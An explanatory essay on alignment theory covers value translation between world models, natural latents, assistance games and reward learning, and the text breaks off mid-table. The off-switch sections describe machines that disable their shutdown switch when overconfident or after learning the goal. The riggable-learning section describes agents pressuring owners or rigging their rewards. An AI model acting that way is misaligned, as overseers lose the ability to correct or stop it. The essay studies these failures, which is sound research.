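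Current models also tend to do what people ask, but this may not settle the question of motivation. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, attributes this behavior to imitation. When the next letter in a training text is "a", the model learns to output "a" in that context. It doesn't have to want to imitate the writer, whereas a person who sees someone skateboarding takes it up only if they want to. Since people often respond helpfully to requests, a model that imitates them often does so too. This explanation is close to the exception Wentworth made in 2020.

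Byrnes argues that without imitation, knowing what people want gives an AI no reason to help them. In his example, an observer with no social instincts watches Ahmed queue for ice cream and learns that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queueing is a way to get it. This may be useful if the observer wants ice cream too, but it doesn't make the observer care whether Ahmed gets any. Hunters and soldiers similarly reason about the minds of those they are about to kill without wanting to help them.

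Byrnes estimates that imitation accounts for 99% of what makes language models competent. In an example he calls somewhat made up, a model's chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem is 10^−50 before training, 0.1% after it has learned to predict text, and 30% after later training. On a logarithmic scale, about 95% of this improvement comes from imitation, but much of that is progress from random characters to readable mathematics. The later training makes success 300 times as likely, and it could still strongly affect whether the model solves a problem honestly or cheats.

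Byrnes expects future AI, of a kind nobody has built yet, to get its abilities from reinforcement learning alone. Its designers would have to write the reward function in code, where they can't write "keep the fish healthy" and rely on a shared understanding of the words. He therefore expects the return of a problem researchers worried about in the 2010s, in which AI follows its instructions to the letter and misses their point. He also thinks the risk grows for language models as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

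In Bostock's account, current models learn values by pointing to a persona, a character based largely on some kind of person. A fairly small number of examples of helpful behaviour can make a model helpful in many situations, because it already has a concept of a helpful person. Bostock accepts that this works today, but worries that heavy reinforcement learning would change the persona in ways that people wouldn't choose for their own development. One commenter replied that the motives developers have already reinforced would probably persist. Another pointed out that humans who made themselves far more intelligent would also lack a kind superintelligence to imitate.

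Some researchers think current methods will be enough. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. The article argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. For the pointers problem, the success of current models is evidence that a machine can have both the right concept and the motive to act on it. It is weaker evidence about machines that learn mainly from rewards, because current models learned the concept and much of the behaviour from the same human text.

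### Looking for the pointer inside the machine

Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, proposes to find the right variable by looking inside the AI. Researchers would first learn to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, then choose one that makes a good goal and redirect the AI's problem-solving towards it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes the last step as finding the parts of an AI that work like a utility function and replacing them with the user's values, expressed in the AI's own concepts. It estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on this approach full-time.

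The plan would provide a way to tell which variable is the right one, as Wentworth requested in his reply to Ngo. It relies on the idea of natural abstractions, which are concepts that very different minds would all arrive at because of how the world works.

Wentworth's clearest example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, an observer can predict the gas only from its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from the physics of the gas. Both of Wentworth's questions have good answers here. The energy variable in one observer's model corresponds to the energy variable in another's, and "corresponds" means that both carry the same lasting information about the gas.

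Few concepts are as simple as the energy of a gas. Wentworth reports that the mathematics developed so far can identify which information different parts of a system must share, but reveals much less about how a mind would represent that information. He and Lorell understand even less about how the structure of the world ends up inside a trained neural network. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by a researcher studying this work, criticizes it for having too few worked examples and connecting the mathematics to them too loosely.

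A commenter on *The Plan* doubts that the approach can reach the concepts people care about most. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans because of the kind of minds humans have, and an AI with a different kind of mind might have no use for them.

The warden's concept of "healthy" is partly a natural abstraction and partly a human one. Oxygen affects every fish in the lake, so any good model of the lake is likely to include it. But whether a lake full of old fish counts as healthy depends on what people want from a lake, and a machine could predict everything that happens there without classifying the lake as healthy or unhealthy.

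## Carrying a goal from one world model to another

An agent can make its own goal impossible to evaluate by improving its world model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes a machine that has learned classical physics and must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. This is the pointers problem within a single agent, so a method that works when an agent changes its own model might also help when a machine serves a person whose model differs from its own.

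We can compare the proposed methods on the lake. Suppose the owner's new machine has a model with three states:

| State | Chance that the sonar reads "healthy" | Next year, if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding fish | 0.8 | Breeding fish |
| Old fish | 0.8 | Few fish |
| Few fish | 0.2 | Few fish |

Restocking a lake in any state leads to breeding fish. The warden's model has the same two states as before, healthy and depleted, and the same sonar. In that model, a lake stays as it is if left alone, and restocking makes it healthy. Breeding fish clearly correspond to "healthy" and few fish to "depleted", but it is harder to say which state a lake full of old fish corresponds to.

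### Matching how the models behave

De Blanc's method needs an old model, a new model and a utility function over the old model's states. Both models must have a finite number of hidden states and use the same actions and observations. The method produces a utility for every new state, in three steps:

1. **Set up two maps.** One map, φ, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The other goes from old states to new ones.
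2. **Measure the mismatch.** Translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, translate the prediction back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do this for every state and action, compare what the models predict the agent will observe, and then repeat everything in the other direction. The measure of mismatch is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and large when one gives a low probability to something the other expects.
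3. **Carry the utility across.** Search for the maps with the smallest total mismatch. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it maps to.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc ran a search ten times from random starting points, which led to several different maps, and this was the best:

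| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding old square | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about equally | 3 | 4 |
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would be worth 1 and the new middle square about 0.5.

No map could be perfect here, because crossing four squares takes three moves and crossing five takes four. Moving right from the new middle square always takes the agent to the fourth square, but translating that move through the old model predicts the fourth square with probability 0.36, the right end with probability 0.50 and no movement with probability 0.14. The original goal still works despite these errors because the agent can see when it is at the right end.

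A lake full of old fish is harder to classify because its sonar readings match those of a healthy lake, but its future matches that of a depleted one. With the figures above, the best map counts it as 22% healthy and 78% depleted. Leaving it alone is then worth 2.2 and restocking 7.1, so the machine restocks.

The 22% is a compromise between mispredicting the sonar and mispredicting next year's fish. It has nothing to do with what the owner wants from a lake, although the decision seems sensible. If the sonar were right 99% of the time instead of 80%, counting old fish as depleted would make the sonar predictions much worse. The best map would then count the lake as 49% healthy, even though the fish and the owner's wishes hadn't changed.

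De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover an agent that gets new sensors, or models that divide time into steps of different lengths. He suggests studying how people handle ontological crises, since a machine meant to serve human values might need to reinterpret those values the same way people do.

### One loose model for every hypothesis

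Kosoy, responding to Wentworth's essay, proposes specifying what the goal refers to before the agent starts learning. The designer writes down a model that contains the things the goal is about and assigns a reward to each of its states. The model is a POMDP, except that for each state and action it deliberately allows a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single one.

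Every hypothesis the agent considers must be a refinement of this loose model. A refinement can have any number of states, but it must include an interpretation that maps each one to a state of the loose model. Once translated through this interpretation, its predictions must fall within the range the loose model allows. Each state has the same reward as the state it maps to. The agent therefore has a reward under every hypothesis from the start, and it can learn which hypothesis is true in the usual way without an ontological crisis.

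This also explains how a goal can be stated in terms of a model that gets many details wrong. The loose model only has to be vague enough that the truth is one of its refinements.

Getting the right amount of vagueness is difficult, though. Suppose the owner's loose model has the states "healthy" and "depleted". A healthy lake left alone must stay healthy with probability at least 0.7, and the sonar may read "healthy" for at most 30% of depleted lakes. Old fish can't count as healthy under these rules, because they will be gone next year. They can't count as depleted either, because the sonar reads "healthy" 80% of the time. The machine's three-state model therefore has no permitted interpretation, and no evidence could lead an agent built this way to believe it.

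If the owner drops both limits, old fish can count as either. As with actions A and B in Kosoy's earlier example, the agent then can't learn from any observation which interpretation is right, so its decision depends on the initial probabilities. If these probabilities are equal, leaving the lake alone is worth 5 and restocking is worth 6.

Kosoy recognises both difficulties. The loose model should not build in dogmatic assumptions about what the agent can observe, and it is still an open question what an agent can be guaranteed to learn when hypotheses are indistinguishable.

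### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents who may use entirely different latent variables but make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. For example, if someone rolls a biased die many times, the early rolls help to predict the later ones only by revealing the bias.
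- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂. For example, any small patch of a photograph of a red bicycle may be enough to show that the bicycle is red.

The theorem assumes that each agent's latents meet the mediation condition. The first agent can then be certain that its latent is a function of the second agent's latents, whatever they are, if and only if its own latent also meets the redundancy condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each agent's latents can be calculated from the other's.

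The "if" part holds because the second agent's latents must capture anything X₁ and X₂ have in common, or they wouldn't fully explain the connection between the two. Redundancy makes the first agent's latent one of those things. For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent. This meets the mediation condition trivially, so a latent that can always be translated must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must be a function of X₂.

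To carry a goal from the warden to the machine, we therefore need the warden's "healthy" to be redundant. Let X₁ and X₂ be two sonar surveys from the same week. Before any survey, the warden's uncertainty about the fish is 0.97 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A single survey leaves 0.70 bits, so redundancy fails badly. But if X₁ and X₂ are batches of 15 surveys each, either batch alone leaves only about 0.018 bits.

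The theorem still holds when its conditions are only approximately met. The uncertainty left after translation is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, which here is 0 + 2 × 0.018, or about 0.04 bits. Someone who knew the values of the machine's latent variables would know almost exactly what the warden means by "healthy", as far as the sonar can show it.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. Knowing either batch leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

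At the lake, the translation counts old fish as healthy, because breeding fish and old fish give the same sonar readings. The three methods therefore disagree:

| Method | How far old fish count as healthy | Leave alone | Restock |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's map | 22% | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| Kosoy's loose model, with equal initial probabilities | 50% | 5 | 6 |
| Natural latents, using this week's surveys | 100% | 10 | 4 |

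Also using next year's surveys would distinguish breeding fish from old fish, but the theorem wouldn't apply. It requires the two agents to make the same predictions, and the warden expects a healthy lake to stay healthy. This is a serious restriction, because the owner bought the machine for its better predictions. The guarantee covers only the parts of the world where the warden's predictions were already as good as the machine's.

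The agents must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and a natural latent must exist. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either part alone and the two parts are otherwise unrelated. In practice, most interesting cases are approximate.

### How well the guarantee holds up

Small differences between the agents' predictions can ruin the translation. In the 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the output always equals the input, while the other is almost certain that the equipment is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2^50.

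The first agent's natural latent is the entire message. The second agent's is empty, because in its model the input and output have nothing in common. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits. The agents' predictions are fairly close by the measure Wentworth and Lorell use, since about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to move either agent to the other's view.

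The example is artificial. A person unsure whether the equipment worked would probably keep a separate model for each possibility rather than look for a single set of concepts that covered both. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to construct latents that limits the damage, although the limit weakens as the number of variables grows. Even so, the example shows that two agents can make predictions that are close by a standard measure and still not share their concepts.

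Another difficulty is that we often can't work out a cause exactly from its effects. In an example from the comments on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the temperature affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature. The temperature is therefore a "stochastic" natural latent, which meets a weaker redundancy condition. A coarser variable, whether the temperature is above or below the point where both change, meets the full condition.

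In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate natural latent of the stricter kind exists too. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an error in it that they couldn't repair. A year later, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell proved the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

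The new proof showed that the stricter latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. Other contributors have since reduced this factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the true value is about 2. If the stochastic latent's total error is 0.01 bits, a factor of 2 would allow the stricter latent an error of only 0.02 bits, while a factor of 96 allows 0.96 bits, which is nearly all the information a yes-or-no variable can hold.

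The evidence from brains and trained networks is less direct. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) reports that models trained on different languages represent sentences in similar ways, and relates these representations to human brain activity. It suggests that people who speak different languages also arrive at similar concepts because they learn them in a shared world. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) gives a more cautious summary, in which most results find some convergence, some of the time, between models trained for similar tasks, but how much they converge is unclear.

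This kind of similarity supports the general idea, but it is weaker than mediation and redundancy, which have to hold for the particular variable a goal is about. Agreement between machines also may not help people much. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two systems could independently learn the same distinction even if no human concept describes it adequately.

In *Condensation*, Demski presents Sam Eisenstat's theory of shared concepts, which serves a similar purpose to Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. It also sets out when two agents will use the same latent variables.

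### When there are no ghosts

All of these methods look for something in the new model that corresponds to what a person values. Sometimes nothing does, as in Wentworth's example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

In his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski argues that the simplest version of this case isn't a problem. If ghosts don't exist, none of them are unhappy, and nobody has to do anything. The case is also not very difficult if the person's beliefs already include a sensible response to learning that ghosts don't exist, because an AI that understood those beliefs could follow that response.

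Demski therefore makes the case harder. Imagine a community whose members try to keep the ghosts of their ancestors happy. They explain honesty, diligence and the rule against murdering relatives by what the ghosts want. One of them learns that there are no ghosts, and could react in at least three ways:

- **Keep the values and drop the explanation.** Lying and murder are still wrong, even though no ghost objects to them.
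- **Drop every value that the ghosts explained.** The person still enjoys physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, but no longer cares much about truth, life or family.
- **Sort through the values.** The person tries to work out what they would have come to value anyway and where the belief in ghosts distorted their values.

The person may not trust their natural reaction. Someone who would respond by giving up on truth and family might be horrified, beforehand, at the idea that an AI would take this response as evidence of what they had valued all along. They would want time to think, and perhaps help from someone wiser. Demski considers this the essence of the mismatch between models. An AI could predict the person's reaction perfectly and still not know what it should do for them.

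How much a person's values depend on believing in the ghosts is partly an empirical question. A person may love their family for many reasons and mention the ghosts only when asked to justify it, in which case most of the love will remain when they stop believing. Similarly, people who light incense for the ghosts may also like the smell, or like doing what their neighbours do. An AI that stopped providing incense because there were no ghosts could take away something they value.

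### Who decides what corresponds

Demski doubts that an AI should look for the best translation between two models and then act on it. The best available translation may still be bad, and he would prefer the AI to fail gracefully in that case. He also questions why the person being helped would want a translation. That person wants the AI's estimates to be accurate about the things they care about, and has to judge this using their own model.

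People can make such judgements about minds that understand more than they do. Demski imagines a psychiatrist, also trained in philosophy and research psychology, who won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. A patient might trust this psychiatrist's assessment of their depression more than their own, even without being able to follow the theory. In the same way, a person could believe that an AI's estimates of depression are more accurate than their own. The standard has to be agreement with the truth, as the person understands it, because an AI could meet a standard of agreement with the person's own estimate by deceiving them.

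In his discussion with Wentworth, Demski goes further and argues that an AI should use a person's prior as well as their utility function. A prior is what someone believes before considering the evidence, including how they would respond to different kinds of evidence. He gives the example of an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. Even with exactly the right utility function, it may make plans that the person has good reason not to trust.

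Suppose the machine finds parasites in the lake's mud and puts the probability that the fish are healthy at 0.3. Using the warden's utilities and its own beliefs, it values leaving the fish alone at 3 and restocking at 6.8. The warden, who still puts the probability at 0.6, expects restocking to be worth 0.4 less than leaving the fish alone. But if the warden believes that the fish are healthy in about 35% of the lakes the machine rates at 0.3, the rating is evidence by the warden's own standards and lowers the warden's probability to 0.35. Restocking is then the better choice, worth 6.6 compared with 3.5. Demski concludes that using the person's prior loses nothing if the person trusts the AI's model, because an AI with that prior would trust the model too.

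The drawback is that the person may not trust a model that is right. If the warden considers the machine's ratings meaningless, an AI using the warden's prior will leave the lake alone, and the fish may die.

When Demski made a similar proposal earlier, many readers objected that human beliefs are too unreliable to build into a powerful AI. He replies that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, which may differ a great deal from the one their behaviour reveals. People often revise their concepts after learning that something they valued isn't real. An AI could learn which kinds of revision they approve of and apply those to ghosts.

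Kosoy agrees that the AI needs the user's prior, but asks how an AI with the same prior and goal could do better than a user who already acts almost optimally given that prior. Kosoy answers that the AI can have different actions and observations. These may include access to a programmable computer, which would let the AI consider hypotheses that the user couldn't work through alone.

Wentworth still thinks a general method for matching variables probably exists. It would fail in cases such as the ghosts, but it could then report an error instead of returning a wrong answer. If natural abstractions work as he expects, such errors would be fairly rare. He accepts that there is no obviously correct way to handle them, and that the best solution would also need an account of how people ought to revise their concepts.

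Natural latents don't by themselves provide a method that reliably reports its failures. Such a method would be very useful, because people would only have to think hard about the cases it couldn't handle. At the lake, the conditions are met almost perfectly, but the translation counts old fish as healthy without reporting an error. A warden who learned the age of the fish would disagree. The method might not report an error in the case of the ghosts either. If the community judges its ancestors' mood from the harvest and the fishing, the variable that best explains both may be the weather, and an AI meant to please the ancestors could end up trying to make it rain.

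Demski's approach handles the old fish better, since it depends on how the warden would revise the concept of "healthy" after learning how old the fish are. But it is much further from being a procedure. De Blanc's method can run on a small model today, and Wentworth and Lorell's conditions can be checked with a calculation. Demski describes what an AI should learn from people, but doesn't give a way to extract an endorsed prior from them or to choose between two people who would revise the same concept differently.

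## Treating the goal itself as unknown

So far, the lake's owner has written a utility function, and the machine has had to work out what that function refers to. The owner could instead leave the function unfinished and have the machine learn the rest. The machine then has to reason about both the condition of the fish and what the owner wants. Researchers usually represent what a person wants by a reward parameter, θ (theta), which is one or more numbers that determine how good each outcome is. θ is latent for the machine but not for the owner, whose choices depend on it. Those choices are therefore evidence about θ, just as a sonar reading is evidence about the fish.

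Working backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it is called inverse reinforcement learning.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with a robot that infers a person's reward and adopts it. First, a robot that infers from someone's morning routine that they want coffee would then want coffee itself, when it should want the person to have some. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. But someone who makes a cup as efficiently as possible teaches a watching robot less than someone who stops to show it where the spare coffee is.

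Their alternative is now known as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward function that only the human knows. The game starts with a random draw of the state of the world and the reward parameter θ from a prior that both players know, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state s and choose actions, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot. Both then get the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), though the robot doesn't see it. Because learning about θ helps the robot get more reward for both players, the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach.

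In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. The value of p paperclips and q staples is θp + (1 − θ)q, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items. Suppose the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If the robot sees two staples, it believes that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, with an average of 1/6.

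The robot can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. It will learn nothing more, so it can use the average θ as if it were the true one. The 90 staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, the mixed batch 50 and the paperclips 15, so the robot makes staples.

The human can do better by thinking about what the robot will infer. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make the mixed batch, worth 50. The human should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach this way, even if the robot's software assumes they are simply doing the task well.

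They also tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. A teaching demonstrator visited both good areas, and the robot then did better on every measure.

### A written reward as evidence

A person who writes a reward function also gives evidence about θ. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward for targets, dirt and grass but doesn't think of lava, which the robot later encounters.

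The robot should ask why Alice wrote what she did. The method assumes that she is likely to choose a written reward if it leads to behaviour she truly wants in the places she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The training environment had no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains her choice exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass from the written reward but nothing about lava.

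This uncertainty has no effect if the robot maximises expected reward. If it thinks that crossing a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −5 or +5, the average is 0 and it drives straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot draw a sample of possible reward functions, score each step by the lowest reward that any of them gave it, and choose the path with the best total. This robot drove onto lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when Alice had given it no category for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into the three known kinds of terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

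A robot this cautious would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will be better for the robot to ask the designer than to avoid whatever it is unsure about. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, for example, there might be no simple formula over those values that matched what Alice wanted.

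### The off switch

Uncertainty about a goal can also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose the lake machine can put a chemical in the water that kills parasites but also kills the plants. If the owner cares only about the fish, this is worth +10. If the owner also loves the plants, it is worth −20. The machine thinks the first is true with probability 0.6, and it has three options:

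- **Act** without asking, worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- **Stop**, worth 0.
- **Defer**, by announcing the plan and letting the owner switch it off. An owner who knows what they want allows the plan if it is worth +10 and stops it otherwise, so this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a machine never does worse by deferring to a rational human than by acting or stopping on its own, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring helps because the machine learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. If lightning switched the machine off half the time, it would learn nothing about the action and would have no reason to leave itself exposed to the lightning.

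People make mistakes, though, and the machine has less to gain from deferring as it becomes more confident. The last column shows how often the owner could make the wrong choice before deferring stopped being the best option.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act | Defer to a perfect owner | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

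A machine that is certain the plan is good will defer only to an owner who never makes a mistake. Sometimes people would want the machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, under several models of imperfect humans, a machine without uncertainty disables the switch.

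Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### When deference ends

A machine can be certain of something false. Suppose the designers never considered that the owner might love the plants, so the machine's prior gives the −20 case a probability of zero. If the owner switches the machine off, it can only treat this as a mistake, and no number of repeats will raise that probability above zero. If it assumes the owner makes mistakes 5% of the time, deferring is worth 9.5 and acting is worth 10, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives several cases in which a programming error in the reward function removes the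 incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argues for machines whose obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as only that one small, verified module works correctly.

*Human Control* (2023) proves that the machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should, but this guarantee also has demanding conditions. The proof assumes that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what the human has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation, even a machine helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

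A machine can also stop deferring because it has succeeded in learning the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about the goal. If there are other sources, the machine might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. Once it has learned everything its owner could teach it, deferring to an owner who sometimes makes mistakes can only make its decisions worse. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether this end to deference is desirable or a flaw.

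If the machine has learned what the owner wants, the owner loses nothing when it stops deferring. But a machine with a faulty prior may be just as confident, and the owner may have no way to tell which kind they have. People want an off switch partly to stop machines with faulty priors, and the argument from uncertainty is weakest in that case.

### What behaviour can't reveal

As *The Pointers Problem* points out, choices reveal nothing about the value of things they can't affect, such as the recovery of Parfit's stranger.

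An assistant can partly get around this by giving people new choices. If the assistant could send medicine to the stranger, the well-wisher could ask it to, and asking is an action in an assistance game. But the assistant would then be relying on what people say, which covers only the matters they think to raise.

There is a deeper difficulty even for things people can affect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all of a person's biases. Suppose a warden restocks the lake whenever the sonar reads "depleted". At least four explanations fit:

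- The warden wants healthy fish and plans fairly well.
- The warden wants dead fish and plans so badly that every choice has the opposite effect.
- The warden wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- The warden plans perfectly and wants only to perform exactly these actions.

These explanations make the same predictions in every situation, so further observation can't distinguish between them. Any reward fits any behaviour if we choose the right planner.

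Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. By this measure, the third and fourth explanations are among the simplest possible, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour itself. The second is about as simple as the first, because a program can turn one into the other with only a couple of minus signs.

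They also argue, without a full proof, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

People can still work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. A machine needs some of these assumptions too. Assistance games usually assume that the human chooses better actions more often than worse ones, which rules out the warden who wants dead fish. But this assumption can mislead, because a mistake that someone makes repeatedly will look like a preference.

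So the result shows only that machines need more than records of behaviour to learn what people want. Human writing is full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, and a language model can learn from these. Taking those judgements as good evidence is itself a normative assumption, though it seems a reasonable one.

### Learners that steer what they learn

In Demski's hard wireheading problem, a machine influences the goal it is still learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. The child can ask either parent and treats the answer as final. Being a banker is the easier goal to satisfy, so it gives a reward of 10, while being a doctor gives 1. The possible failures depend on what the parents would say.

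| What the parents would say | Type of learning | What asking does |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | Reveals a fact that the child can't change |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Unriggable, but influenceable | The choice of parent can change the answer but not the odds |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing a parent |

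Learning is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent discovers. It is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the goal it will have on average, and riggable otherwise.

An agent with a riggable learning process may accept a loss that is bad for every goal it might have. Suppose reaching the mother reduces the child's reward by 2. This loss makes both a banker and a doctor worse off, but the child accepts it because 10 − 2 is more than 1.

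Unriggable learning can go wrong too. In another of the paper's examples, an agent plays white or black at chess depending on a coin toss, and gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets a reward if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

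Armstrong and colleagues describe a "counterfactual" method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, the child's goal could be whatever the mother would have said if asked, regardless of which parent the child actually asks.

In an assistance game, θ is set before play begins, so the learning is uninfluenceable as long as the machine's model of the human is right. A machine that has pressured the owner into saying yes should give the answer little weight, just as it should ignore a sonar display it has taped over. If its model treats every yes as sincere, it again has a reason to pressure the owner. The game also assumes that θ never changes, but real people's preferences do, and an assistant that spends all day with someone may be one of the causes.

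### Making assistance games workable

For years, assistance games were too hard to solve except in tiny examples. The original paper showed how to turn one into a POMDP whose hidden state combines the state of the world with θ, but POMDPs are themselves hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed by using the fact that the human knows everything the robot knows. Even so, experiments typically had only about ten possible goals.

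*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the human can see the plan for the house. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7% of the house. They suggest that PPO worked poorly because the assistant had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy signal.

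AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

The assistant also needs a simulated human to train with. Simulated humans trained only to earn reward built houses much faster than real people, and those trained only to imitate people built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. The best model combined imitation with planning. Its data came from just 18 recorded sessions with five people.

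Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants they trained in ways similar to current language models. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next. The other started from the first and learned to imitate an expert human assistant. Each worked with the same simulated human on houses that weren't in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
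|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
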